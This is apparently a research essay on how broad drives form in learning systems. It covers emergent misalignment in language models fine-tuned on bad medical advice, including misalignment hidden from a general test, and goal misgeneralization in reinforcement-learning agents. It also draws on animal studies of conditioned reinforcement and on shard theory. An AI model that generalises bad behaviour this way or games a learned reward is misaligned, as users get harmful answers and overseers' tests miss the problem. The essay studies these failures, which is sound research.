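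*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports an attempt to train a model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned more generally. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. The researchers then mixed in good advice from other fields. The general misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad. It disappeared when only one in 12 was bad, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

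The researchers succeeded by directly penalising changes outside medicine. They wrote parallel examples in other fields, such as finance, and penalised the model whenever its predictions on them moved away from those of the original model. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers on the general test. When the penalty was weak, some models passed the general test but became widely misaligned once the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. These models had still learned the general solution, but too weakly for the test to detect it.

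The researchers compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and two small adapters that modify the model's weights, one with a single component and one with 32. In all three, the general solution fitted the bad medical advice better, usually with a smaller change to the model. Noise also damaged it less. A narrow solution turned into the general one when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples.

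It is strange that a model trained to misbehave everywhere should predict bad medical advice better than one trained to misbehave only in medicine. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow model has to decide whether a question is medical, and pays heavily when it gets this wrong. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.32 bits. The narrow model gives it 0.9 on 95% of questions, but 0.01 on the 5% that it doesn't recognise as medical. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is also higher:

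$$0.95\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}+0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}\approx0.48\text{ bits}$$

One commenter doubts this, because models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another replies that a little uncertainty is enough, because even a model that is 95% sure must hedge unless it follows an unconditional rule. Nobody in the discussion had tested this directly.

The difference in loss could also be explained by the extra penalty on the narrow model, since a learner given a second objective will usually do worse on the first. The return to the general solution is stronger evidence, because it happened after the penalty was removed. However, repeated training on about four examples could produce a narrow solution in the smallest adapter without any penalty, though such models gave much less bad advice and sometimes gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

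In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by varying the learning rate during training. They tested 29 schedules on one model and one field, and none produced a model that was better aligned in general and fit the narrow data at least as well.

The data may matter as much as the training. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds that misalignment appears more readily when the test questions share an underlying structure with the training examples and when they leave more room for a coherent harmful answer. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that adding simple system prompts (standing instructions given to a model) reduced how far the bad behaviour spread, possibly because a distinctive prompt gives the model an easy condition to attach the behaviour to.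 Specifying "misbehave when this prompt is present" might take only a few more bits than specifying "misbehave".

These experiments support one part of the compression argument, that an unconditional rule can be easier to learn than a conditional one. If the robot has never had a day without a chore, it may learn "open cupboards" more easily than "open cupboards when the chore requires it". But the model learned by imitating examples, not from many separate rewards, and it generalized a way of answering questions rather than the pursuit of something like information or resources.

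The general solution was short only because the model had already learned, before fine-tuning, to connect bad medical advice with other kinds of bad behaviour. One commenter points out that another model had written the bad advice from a short prompt asking for subtle misalignment, so a brief description of a character may have been enough to reproduce the data. A robot with no concept of "finding things out" would need a longer solution to acquire a drive for information, because it would first have to store the concept.

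### Sharing knowledge instead of goals

Some researchers expect a learner to come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, a process called value systematization. This would require training to compress the learner's goals. In the bit count, however, the planner took 5,000 bits and each goal took 20. If most of what a learner stores is knowledge of how the world works, most of the saving comes from sharing that knowledge across goals, and the goals themselves can stay separate.

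Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some of this sharing is unavoidable. Their agent receives a goal as an input, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the drawer". It can see the full state of a finite world in which it can get from any state to any other. If its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, for every goal with up to $n$ stages, then its policy contains a model of the world. Anyone who can observe its choices can recover the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

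$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a sticking drawer opens on 80% of pulls, and $\delta=0.2$. If the agent can handle goals with 11 stages, the estimate is within 0.2 of the true probability. With 101 stages, it is within 0.063.

The proof works by offering the agent two goals it can't achieve together and seeing which it attempts. In a simplified version, we could ask the robot to commit to opening the drawer on either at most seven or at least eight of its next ten pulls. A competent robot would choose at least eight. If the options were instead at most eight or at least nine, it would choose at most eight. This switch shows that the drawer opens on about 80% of pulls, even if no part of the robot stores this number explicitly.

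Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the next step. Only longer goals require it to learn how the world works. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered an accurate model from agents that still failed completely at some goals, and the model's error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The proof covers only worlds that the agent can observe fully, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result.

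The theorem implies that a general learner has a model that could serve many goals, but not that it has a general drive. The agent receives each goal from outside, and the same model would be equally useful for pursuing the opposite goal. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a general drive. Many of its goals require only that the agent reach some state eventually, with no penalty for delay. A robot that stopped to look in every cupboard on its way to the sink could still satisfy all of those goals. Its curiosity would lower its success rate only if a goal had to be met at the next step, or if looking in a cupboard could make the goal harder to reach. Training would need to penalise lost time to discourage these detours in general.

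### Separate needs that explore together

A learner can also show broad behaviour without unifying its goals. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated a creature with four needs, each met by a different resource. The resources were concentrated in four places on a grid. The creature's internal levels all started too low and steadily ran down, and it had 30,000 steps to learn to keep them near their targets.

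One version had a single network, rewarded for reducing a combined measure of all four shortages. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for reducing one shortage. Both versions had about the same total number of parameters. The second version added up the values its four networks gave each move and chose the move with the highest sum. If the food network valued left at 2 and right at 0, while the water network valued left at 0 and right at 3, the creature went right.

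This gives the food network experience of places it would not have chosen. As Dulberg and colleagues put it, when one network exploits its knowledge, its actions serve as exploration for another. The single network did better when the experimenters made it act randomly for a long period at the start, but the four networks matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random actions. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) repeated the comparison in a variety of worlds and found that the modular design also coped better as the number of needs grew.

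None of the modular creature's networks has a reward for novelty, and no shared network has compressed its four needs into one. The creature might still look curious to an observer, because it keeps moving between different parts of its world. If its needs stopped growing, it could fill up on each resource once and should then stop moving, whereas a creature with a general drive to explore would continue.

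The comparison does not show that separate goals are better than a general drive, because the single network had no such drive either. It had the same four needs in one sum. The way the sum worked may also explain part of its trouble. Halfway through training in one experiment, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, far above its target of 5. The four networks kept the other levels steady, while the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover. Its measure of total need was

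$$D=\sqrt{\sum_i\left|h_i^*-h_i\right|^4}$$

where $h_i$ is the level of need $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its target. With the other needs satisfied, removing a food shortage of 1 normally lowers $D$ by 1. If the stuck level stays in the formula, it contributes $15^4$ to the sum, and removing the same shortage lowers $D$ by only about 0.002. The single network may have neglected food because food had almost stopped producing reward, and not because one network is a poor way to handle several needs.

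A learner could also have separate modules for its skills rather than for its needs. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compares agents on a navigation task where they could see only part of their surroundings. Agents with modules specialised for different functions estimated their situation better, moved more efficiently, and generalised better to new tasks with a similar structure. These agents could reuse the same skills on a new task without acquiring a new goal.

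## How a means to many rewards becomes rewarding in itself

A general drive could also form without any compression. When a learner gets a reward, it comes to value whatever led to that reward. A place or object that leads to many different rewards should therefore gain value from all of them, and in time the learner might want it even when it leads to no reward. Psychologists explained human motives this way decades before anyone trained a neural network.

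### How value spreads backwards

Temporal-difference learning is a common way for a machine to learn a value function step by step. When the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it compares its old estimate for $s$ with a better-informed one, which adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of $s'$. The difference is the prediction error $\delta$, and the learner moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

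$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\delta$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. In many algorithms, a positive error also makes the learner more likely to repeat its last action.

Suppose a rat starts each trial in a box, walks to a hub, and goes from there to whatever the experimenter has provided, which is food on the first trial, water on the second, warmth on the third, and food again on the fourth. Each earns a reward of 1. All values start at zero, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

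| Trial | Reward | Value of the box | Value of the hub | Value of a place that leads only to food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Water | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Warmth | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Food | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

On the second trial, stepping into the hub produces an error of $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ before the rat has drunk anything, and that error strengthens walking to the hub. The hub is now a conditioned reinforcer, and a generalised one because it predicts several rewards. It gains value faster than the place that leads only to food because the rat learns about the hub on every trial.

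Something similar may happen in animal brains. Barto, Singh and Chentanez note in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* that dopamine cell activity in monkeys closely follows this prediction error while the monkeys learn about rewards.

The rat learns to go to the hub and then move on, because it can't collect the hub's learned value again and again as it could a reward. Once that value has reached 1, staying at the hub for another step produces an error of $0.9\times1-1=-0.1$, so the algorithm weakens staying.

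### When the rat no longer wants food

Suppose the hub's value is 1 and the rat loses its taste for food, so that eating earns 0. The hub's value doesn't change at first, because temporal-difference learning adjusts an estimate only when the learner experiences what follows. If the trials continue in the same order, the first meal lowers the value to 0.5, water raises it to 0.75 and warmth to 0.88. After more rounds it settles into a cycle of 0.43, 0.71 and 0.86, which averages two thirds. The value of the place that leads only to food halves with each visit and approaches zero.

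A means to many rewards therefore keeps most of its value when the learner loses interest in one of them. An experimenter who knew only about the food might conclude that the rat had come to want the hub for its own sake. But if the rat lost interest in water and warmth too, the hub's value would also halve with each visit, falling to about 0.03 after five.

It also matters whether the rat can tell which reward is on offer. If it can't, a planner would go to the hub too, since two trips in three lead to something it wants. If a light over the box signals the reward, a planner would stay in the box on food trials as soon as it stopped wanting food. A temporal-difference learner with a single value for the hub would still go there. One that learned a separate value for each light would soon stop going on food trials, without planning.

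### Hull's theory and the trouble with curiosity

The American psychologist Clark Hull based his theory of motivation on this kind of learning. As Singh and colleagues describe it, Hull held that every motive is either a primary drive, such as hunger, thirst, sex or the avoidance of pain, or a drive acquired through learning. Relieving a bodily need reinforces whatever the animal has just done, and a neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies the relief becomes reinforcing too. On this theory, curiosity would resemble the rat's attraction to the hub, because exploring would become rewarding by leading animals to food, water and shelter.

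Experiments soon seemed to contradict this account of curiosity. In 1950, Harry Harlow published work with monkeys and mechanical puzzles that introduced the term "intrinsically motivated", and he argued that the monkeys must have a drive to manipulate things. Other experimenters found that rats crossed an electrified grid to reach unfamiliar territory, and that monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Animals also learned new behaviour when the only reward was a chance to explore.

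These results show that exploring is rewarding, but they don't rule out that it is a conditioned reinforcer, which can also motivate hard work and reinforce new behaviour. Stronger evidence against this is that children explore almost from birth and that exploring, unlike a conditioned reinforcer, stays rewarding without further pairing with other rewards. Singh and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who concluded from this kind of evidence that exploration probably didn't derive from hunger, thirst, fear or similar drives.

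Of these two points, the early start seems more convincing to me than the persistence would be alone.

Behaviour that was rewarded only occasionally usually takes a long time to fade. Exploring is rewarded only occasionally in ordinary life, so a learned taste for it could outlast a short experiment. Neither point rules out that learning adds to an inborn curiosity. Barto and colleagues say only that exploration and manipulation are "not always" secondary reinforcers.

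Familiarity also helps tell the two apart. A conditioned reinforcer gains value as an animal experiences more pairings, whereas a new object becomes less interesting as the animal sees more of it. Berlyne thought that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity all arouse curiosity, and that moderate novelty is the most pleasant. According to Barto and colleagues, new sights and sounds also activate dopamine cells, but the response fades as they become familiar. The value of the rat's hub would instead rise over the first trials.

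### Tokens that buy more than one thing

Even if curiosity is mostly inborn, other general motives could be learned. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* recounts early work in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner showed that a previously neutral click, after accompanying food, could reinforce lever pressing when no food came. In 1953, Skinner argued that a reinforcer linked to several rewards should be stronger and more durable than one linked to a single reward, because an animal usually lacks at least one of them. His examples included money and the attention and approval of other people.

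For decades there was little evidence for this in animals. In 1936, John Wolfe let chimpanzees choose between yellow poker chips, which bought water, and black ones, which bought peanuts. Thirsty chimpanzees generally chose yellow and hungry ones black, but Wolfe didn't include a chip that bought both. Two experiments in the 1960s tried signals linked to more than one reward and found weak, short-lived effects.

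DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) finally produced a lasting effect in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*. Six pigeons worked in a chamber with food at one end and water at the other. The tokens were small lamps that the birds lit by pecking a key. The birds could exchange a green lamp for food, a red lamp for water, and a white lamp for either. Before exchanging tokens, five of the birds had to peck another key up to 150 times, and the sixth up to 250 times.

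In the first test of the white tokens, the birds were short of water but could eat freely in their home cages. At the water end, a single peck earned either a red token or a white one, and both could be exchanged for the same amount of water. The birds earned an average of 3.65 white tokens for every red one, but the ratio ranged from 0.35 to 10.04 among the birds, and only four of the six tended to prefer white. A bird that plans ahead might also choose white, since it takes no more pecks and keeps the option of food open.

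DeFulio and colleagues then raised the number of pecks needed to earn a token. When the birds were hungry and a red or green token took 25 pecks, they stopped earning those tokens. They gave up white tokens to a similar extent only when those took many more pecks, up to 100 in some cases. The birds seemed to want white tokens more, partly because the only tokens at the water end were red and white, so a hungry bird there needed a white one to get food.

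The birds spent most white tokens on water when they were short of water, and nearly all of them on food when they were short of food. DeFulio and colleagues acknowledge that the white tokens' value depended on the current shortage, which makes the tokens less general than Skinner had in mind.

In a follow-up, *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, Tan and Hackenberg (2015) measured in several ways how strongly pigeons wanted tokens. They used six new pigeons and raised the number of pecks required for a token from 1 to as many as 1,500. They also raised the requirement within a session after each token earned, to see when each bird would stop. The figures below are averages across birds. The second row gives the number of pecks per token, on an adjusted scale, beyond which consumption fell proportionally faster than the requirement rose.

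| Measure | Food tokens | Generalised tokens | Water tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated consumption at the lowest price | 721 | 1,009 | 91 |
| Adjusted price at which demand gave way | 331 | 215 | 99 |
| Last price paid when it rose within a session | 280 | 207 | 214 |

Generalised tokens ranked first only on the first measure, and their lead over food tokens there was not clearly reliable. On the last measure, none of the differences were statistically significant. Given a choice between two kinds of token, the birds strongly preferred food tokens to generalised ones and generalised ones to water tokens. The comparison was not quite fair, because a generalised token took one more peck to spend, and the birds were short of both food and water when they worked for generalised tokens.

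The birds' purchases explain the order. They spent most of their generalised tokens on food when the other choice was a water token, and on water when it was a food token. They used the generalised token to get whatever the alternative could not buy, much as a planner would. Tan and Hackenberg add that a token may work partly by guiding a bird towards food, without being rewarding in itself, and that their experiment couldn't separate the two functions.

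None of these experiments permanently stopped the exchange to see how long the birds would keep earning white tokens. Other evidence suggests that they would eventually stop. *Function matters*, a review of research on training animals with clickers, warns that a click may become less effective unless food still sometimes follows it. People in clinics and schools also earn tokens for good behaviour, and *Token Reinforcement and Resistance to Change* (Thrailkill, 2013) notes that the gains in behaviour commonly deteriorate once the programme ends.

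### Sailors, misers and money

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that many adult motives do not fade in this way. His 1937 paper "The Functional Autonomy of Motives" describes a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and later became a wealthy banker, but still longs for the sea. Another example is a miser who keeps piling up useless gold. Allport called such motives functionally autonomous, meaning that they no longer depend on the needs they grew from.

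The hub example suggests two less dramatic explanations for the longing. First, the sailor probably got company, excitement and respect from the sea as well as wages, and becoming rich removed only the need for wages. Second, a banker who never goes back to sea never has the disappointing voyages that would lower the sea's value. To show that the longing is autonomous, somebody would have to send the banker to sea repeatedly, on voyages that met none of their present needs, and find that the longing persisted.

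Money is an even harder case, because it leads to so many rewards that nobody could remove them all. In "Money as Tool, Money as Drug" (2006), Stephen Lea and Paul Webley compared two accounts of why people want it. On the tool account, people want money only for what they can exchange it for. On the drug account, money satisfies some existing motive without providing what that motive evolved to obtain, much as a drug acts on the brain's systems for natural rewards. They thought the tool account explained a great deal but not everything. For example, people respond to the face value of money as well as to what it will buy, and they often find cash unacceptable as a gift even where it would be more useful than a present. Lea and Webley suggested that money may draw on evolved tendencies to trade favours and to play with objects.

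The tool account explains the desire for money as an instrumental calculation, while the drug account explains it as a by-product of more specific inborn motives. A third possibility is conditioned reinforcement, where money gains value from the thousands of purchases that follow it. Hyperinflation comes close to an extinction test because money buys less and less, and people then hurry to get rid of their cash, as the tool account predicts. But they also have good reason to think about what their money will buy tomorrow, so their behaviour reveals little about any learned attachment to it.

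### What artificial agents do when the reward stops

Researchers can switch off an artificial agent's reward completely. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained an agent to reach a green square in a small grid. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for arriving, and each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045. After 6,000 episodes, the researchers removed the caregiver. The agent continued learning, and its performance quickly fell to zero. This is a simple case of extinction, since moving still carried a penalty and reaching the square no longer earned a reward.

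A second agent had an additional network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver was there. After the caregiver left, the agent received the network's predictions as rewards. This agent kept going to the green square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also use these internal rewards to learn to navigate more cluttered grids. But when the network had trained on only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops that earned internal reward without reaching the square.

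The behaviour lasted in the second agent because it had a learned reward, whereas the first had only a learned value. Temporal-difference learning corrects a value when the reward it predicts stops coming, but nothing corrected the reward network after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built that network into the agent, so the experiment doesn't show that a learner would develop one on its own.

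A learned preference can also survive because the learner never gets a chance to unlearn it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, for 3 million steps, and then trained most of them on a second object for another 3 million. When tested in mazes with pairs of objects, agents still favoured the colour or shape of their first goal, even if the second goal didn't share it. In these runs, the second set of mazes contained only the new goal, so the agents, much like Allport's banker, never found out that the old one had become worthless.

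When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second goal. They also valued the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. A natural explanation is that an agent that already expects a reward because an object is red makes little prediction error when it reaches the object, so it learns little about the object's shape. The result is some of the best evidence that serving several rewards can strengthen a learned preference at the expense of more specific ones. However, colour and shape were features of the goals themselves, and the agents did not use them as a means to anything.

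The consequences change if a learner treats the value of a means as a reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where it earns nothing. Occasionally it reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns it to the waiting state. If $M$ is 100 and a full round takes 100 steps on average, an agent that always moves on to the goal earns $(100-1)/100=0.99$ per step.

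Suppose somebody mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of $M/20=5$ because it leads to the goal. Going round now earns 1.05 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and loses 1 per step by the original reward, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect in their example if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

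Such a mistake could come from people's judgements. One common method learns a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. If people prefer clips that end in a promising position, the method may treat that position as the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under one model of how people choose, comparing single steps produces a reward function equal to the value function plus a constant. The agent is then rewarded for the means itself, even after the means stops leading to the goal.

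### Surplus keys

The keys-and-chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues is still the most direct evidence that a trained agent can overvalue a means. An agent trained where keys were scarce went out of its way for keys it could never use. The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn than opening chests because it gave the agent something to aim for more often.

The top right-hand corner of the screen showed the keys the agent already held. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures, even though there were still chests to open. Because it already had those keys, this behaviour looks more like a learned attraction to the sight of a key than a drive for resources.

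Keys were also a means to only one kind of reward, like the pigeons' red tokens and unlike the white ones, so the experiment can't show what happens to a means to many rewards. Nobody tested whether the agent would hoard anything else.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in simpler mazes and varied how often keys were plentiful during training. Most mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents kept collecting too many keys unless at least about one in ten training mazes had more keys than chests.

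They also prove a result that helps explain why an agent learns so little from rare exceptions. Suppose the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and one maze in a thousand has useless surplus keys. An agent that does as badly as possible in those mazes and perfectly in the others loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible average may therefore leave the habit intact.

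Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that choose training mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When the most flexible method could calculate this score exactly, it prevented the problem at every proportion they tried above zero. When it had to estimate the score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training, because the agent rarely did well in such mazes and its attempts were a poor guide to the best possible score.

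The CoinRun result has also held up. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced it and found that agents went for the coin anywhere in a level if the coins had been spread over the last fifth of the level during training. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, retrained a standard agent, which did only 3.63% better than its baseline when the coin was moved, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The game fits the hub example quite well, because the agent came to value the end wall, which had always come just before the reward.

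Which feature gains value can depend on which features the network detects. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. A learner whose rewards all depended on having resources might therefore come to value something that merely looked like the resources in its training.

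### Separating a drive from a calculation

An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by combining devaluation, extinction and tests of how much effort a learner will make. In the earlier rat example, a light signals which reward is on offer. If the walk to the hub also takes effort, the table shows the most effort that each of three learners would make to get there. The first plans, the second relies on a single learned value for the hub, and the third plans but also gets a reward of 0.2 for reaching the hub, whatever follows.

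| Situation | Planner | Learned value | Planner with a reward for the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat wants everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Food unwanted, water on offer | 0.9 | 0.9, later about 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Food unwanted, food on offer | 0 | 0.9, later about 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Nothing wanted | 0 | 0.9, later 0 | 0.2 |

Removing one reward distinguishes the planner from the other two learners, if they are tested when only that reward is on offer. Removing all the rewards beyond the hub and allowing time to learn distinguishes the learner with a learned value for the hub from the one rewarded for the hub itself. Only this third learner has a general drive in the strict sense, because it still gives something up to reach the hub after it has had every chance to learn that the hub no longer leads to any other reward.

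Varying the work required to get something measures how much a learner wants it, and a small drive may not show when the means takes no work to get. Researchers already use this method with people. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities* reviews 31 experiments from 2017 to 2025, including some that compared tokens with primary rewards by varying the work required for each. The answer may depend on the procedure, since raising the requirement between sessions put the pigeons' three kinds of token in a clear order, but raising it within a session did not.

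By these standards, the keys-and-chests experiment was a weak test. The agent had no memory and did no further learning in the test mazes, so extinction could not occur. Collecting a spare key only delayed the next chest, and because the agent's discount factor was 0.999, a detour of 20 steps reduced that chest's value by just 2%. In a better experiment, the keys would open several kinds of lock with different rewards behind them, and some training mazes would have more keys than locks, so that the agent could learn when a key was useless. The experimenter would then remove the rewards one at a time, subtract some reward for each key collected, and let the agent keep learning after the last lock was gone.

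## From context-bound habits to broad values

Shard theory holds that reinforcement can produce both very narrow attachments, such as an agent's pursuit of pictures of keys, and very broad ones, such as a person's love of knowledge. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in an essay on human values, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In the theory, past reinforcement forms shards, which are influences on decisions that certain contexts activate. According to Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), the theory aims to explain how a learner's reinforcement schedule shapes the values it ends up with, in machines as well as people.

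### From a sip of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. When juice reaches the baby's tongue, inborn circuits produce a reward. The brain then reinforces the thoughts and movements that led to the juice, making them more likely in similar situations. At first the baby learns only to grab a juice pouch within reach. Once grabbing works, moving towards a more distant pouch also leads to juice, so the baby learns to do that too. Eventually the baby learns to picture where an unseen pouch might be. Together these responses make up a juice shard. The sight or thought of juice activates it, and it has little influence the rest of the time.

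When the child is old enough to compare plans, the juice shard makes plans that end in juice more likely to be chosen. Pope and Turner call this bidding. Other shards bid at the same time, and the child's choice depends on all the active ones. Although reward formed the juice shard, the shard can favour plans that lead to juice without the child thinking about reward.

In a social example from CHAI, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form a shard for friendship.

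### One drive or many habits

Searching helps the baby find juice, toys and company, so all three rewards should strengthen the habit of searching. But the result could be one general tendency to search or a separate search habit for each reward. Shard theory allows either, and the outcome depends on which situations the brain or network treats as similar.

Suppose the household robot earns ten rewards in each of ten rooms, always by opening a container to find what a chore requires. Under a crude learning rule, each reward adds 1 to the influence of every feature that the robot's network detected when it opened the container. If the network detects only which room the robot is in, the robot ends up with ten habits of strength 10 and no tendency to open anything in an eleventh room. If the network also has a feature for "closed container", that feature gains 100 in influence and prompts the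 robot to open containers in any room.

A feature for "something is missing" would also gain 100. In a familiar room with a chore to do, the urge to open a container is then $100+100+10=210$. In a new room with nothing to find, it is 100, nearly half as strong. This remaining urge looks like a general drive. Training could remove it by including days when nothing is missing and opening things wastes time. The "closed container" feature would then lose influence, while the "something is missing" feature would not.

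Several narrow shards together can also look like a broad drive, much as the simulated creature with four separate needs could look curious. A child with separate shards for juice, biscuits and company could keep going to the kitchen and seem to want options for their own sake.

Values may also spread in ways the theory leaves out. *Shard Theory*, a later essay that asks whether the theory is true for humans, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it doesn't address top-down influences on learning. For instance, someone who reads that a food is poisonous can stop wanting it everywhere at once, without having a bad meal in each place. If such influences are strong, a value that began in one context could broaden faster than it would through separate reinforcement events.

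### The objection from heritability

Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out nearly random and that experience shapes them, with help from some simple inborn reward circuitry. They argue, for example, that genes can't directly specify a fear of death, because they can't encode in advance where in the brain a person's concept of death will form.

The objection is that people's values seem to depend heavily on their genes. Heritability is the share of a population's variation in a trait that genetic differences account for. Twin researchers have estimated an average heritability of 49% across nearly 18,000 human traits, and about 40% for political values. Children's home environment usually explains much less of the variation. Heritability also often increases with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood. If genes set up a few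 rewards before birth and experience did everything else, one might expect genetic influence to shrink with age.

Pope and Turner reply that inborn rewards can differ between people and continue to act throughout life. Pope compares this with an artificial agent, which acts randomly at first and increasingly reflects its reward function as it trains. Pope also guesses that genes explain about half the variation in people's values. He cites fox domestication as evidence that inborn rewards vary, since breeders would otherwise have had nothing to select.

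*Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, by Byrnes, argues that learning from reward leads naturally to heritable personalities. Adults keep learning, so habits that were rewarding only around their parents tend to fade, while their inborn rewards remain. Parents don't control the rewards even during childhood. Byrnes gives the example of a child who enjoys defiant thoughts and might get that reward 3,000 times a day, while parents offer praise, which the child may not even like, only a few times a day.

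This reply shows that heritable values don't refute shard theory. But heritability can't show whether people have inborn general drives. Openness to new experience is about 40% heritable, and genes could affect it by changing a general reward for novelty or by changing how rewarding particular activities are. Genes could also act through the body. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests, for example, that a small, weak person has more reason to learn to fear aggressive people.

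### A mouse, a piece of cheese and a corner

The most direct test of shard theory is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised. The team examined the inside of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the team put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

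Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time. The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight line and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.

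An ordinary planner's choices should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. If cheese gives a reward of 10 and $\gamma=0.99$, cheese 20 steps away is worth 8.2, whether it lies just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. Yet the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers took the number of steps into account. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a blog post by the same team, reports that they had predicted this from shard theory, since nearby cheese should activate a cheese shard more strongly.

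The successful prediction is only moderate evidence for shards, because a network that is bad at tracing paths might use straight-line distance as a rough estimate of the walk. The team also expected the mouse to choose cheese more often when the fork was closer to the corner, because such forks are more like the places where it had found cheese in training. After controlling for the other distances, they found the opposite. The strongest predictor was the cheese's own distance from the corner, and this does fit the theory, since the mouse was more attracted to cheese closer to the corner, where the cheese had always been in training.

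A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes and checked whether the network's most likely move at the fork changed.

They also calculated a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activity when cheese is in the maze and subtracting its activity in the same maze without cheese. They calculated a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing mazes whose top-right end was higher or lower. They then added these vectors to the network's activity, or subtracted them from it, as the mouse moved.

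| Intervention | Effect at the fork |
|---|---|
| Replace cheese channels, cheese in the same place | Likeliest move changes in 11% of mazes |
| Replace cheese channels, cheese in a different place | Likeliest move changes in 40% of mazes |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Mouse much less likely to choose the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | Little change |
| Add the top-right vector | Mouse more likely to choose the corner |
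| Subtract the top-right vector | Mouse no less likely to choose the corner |

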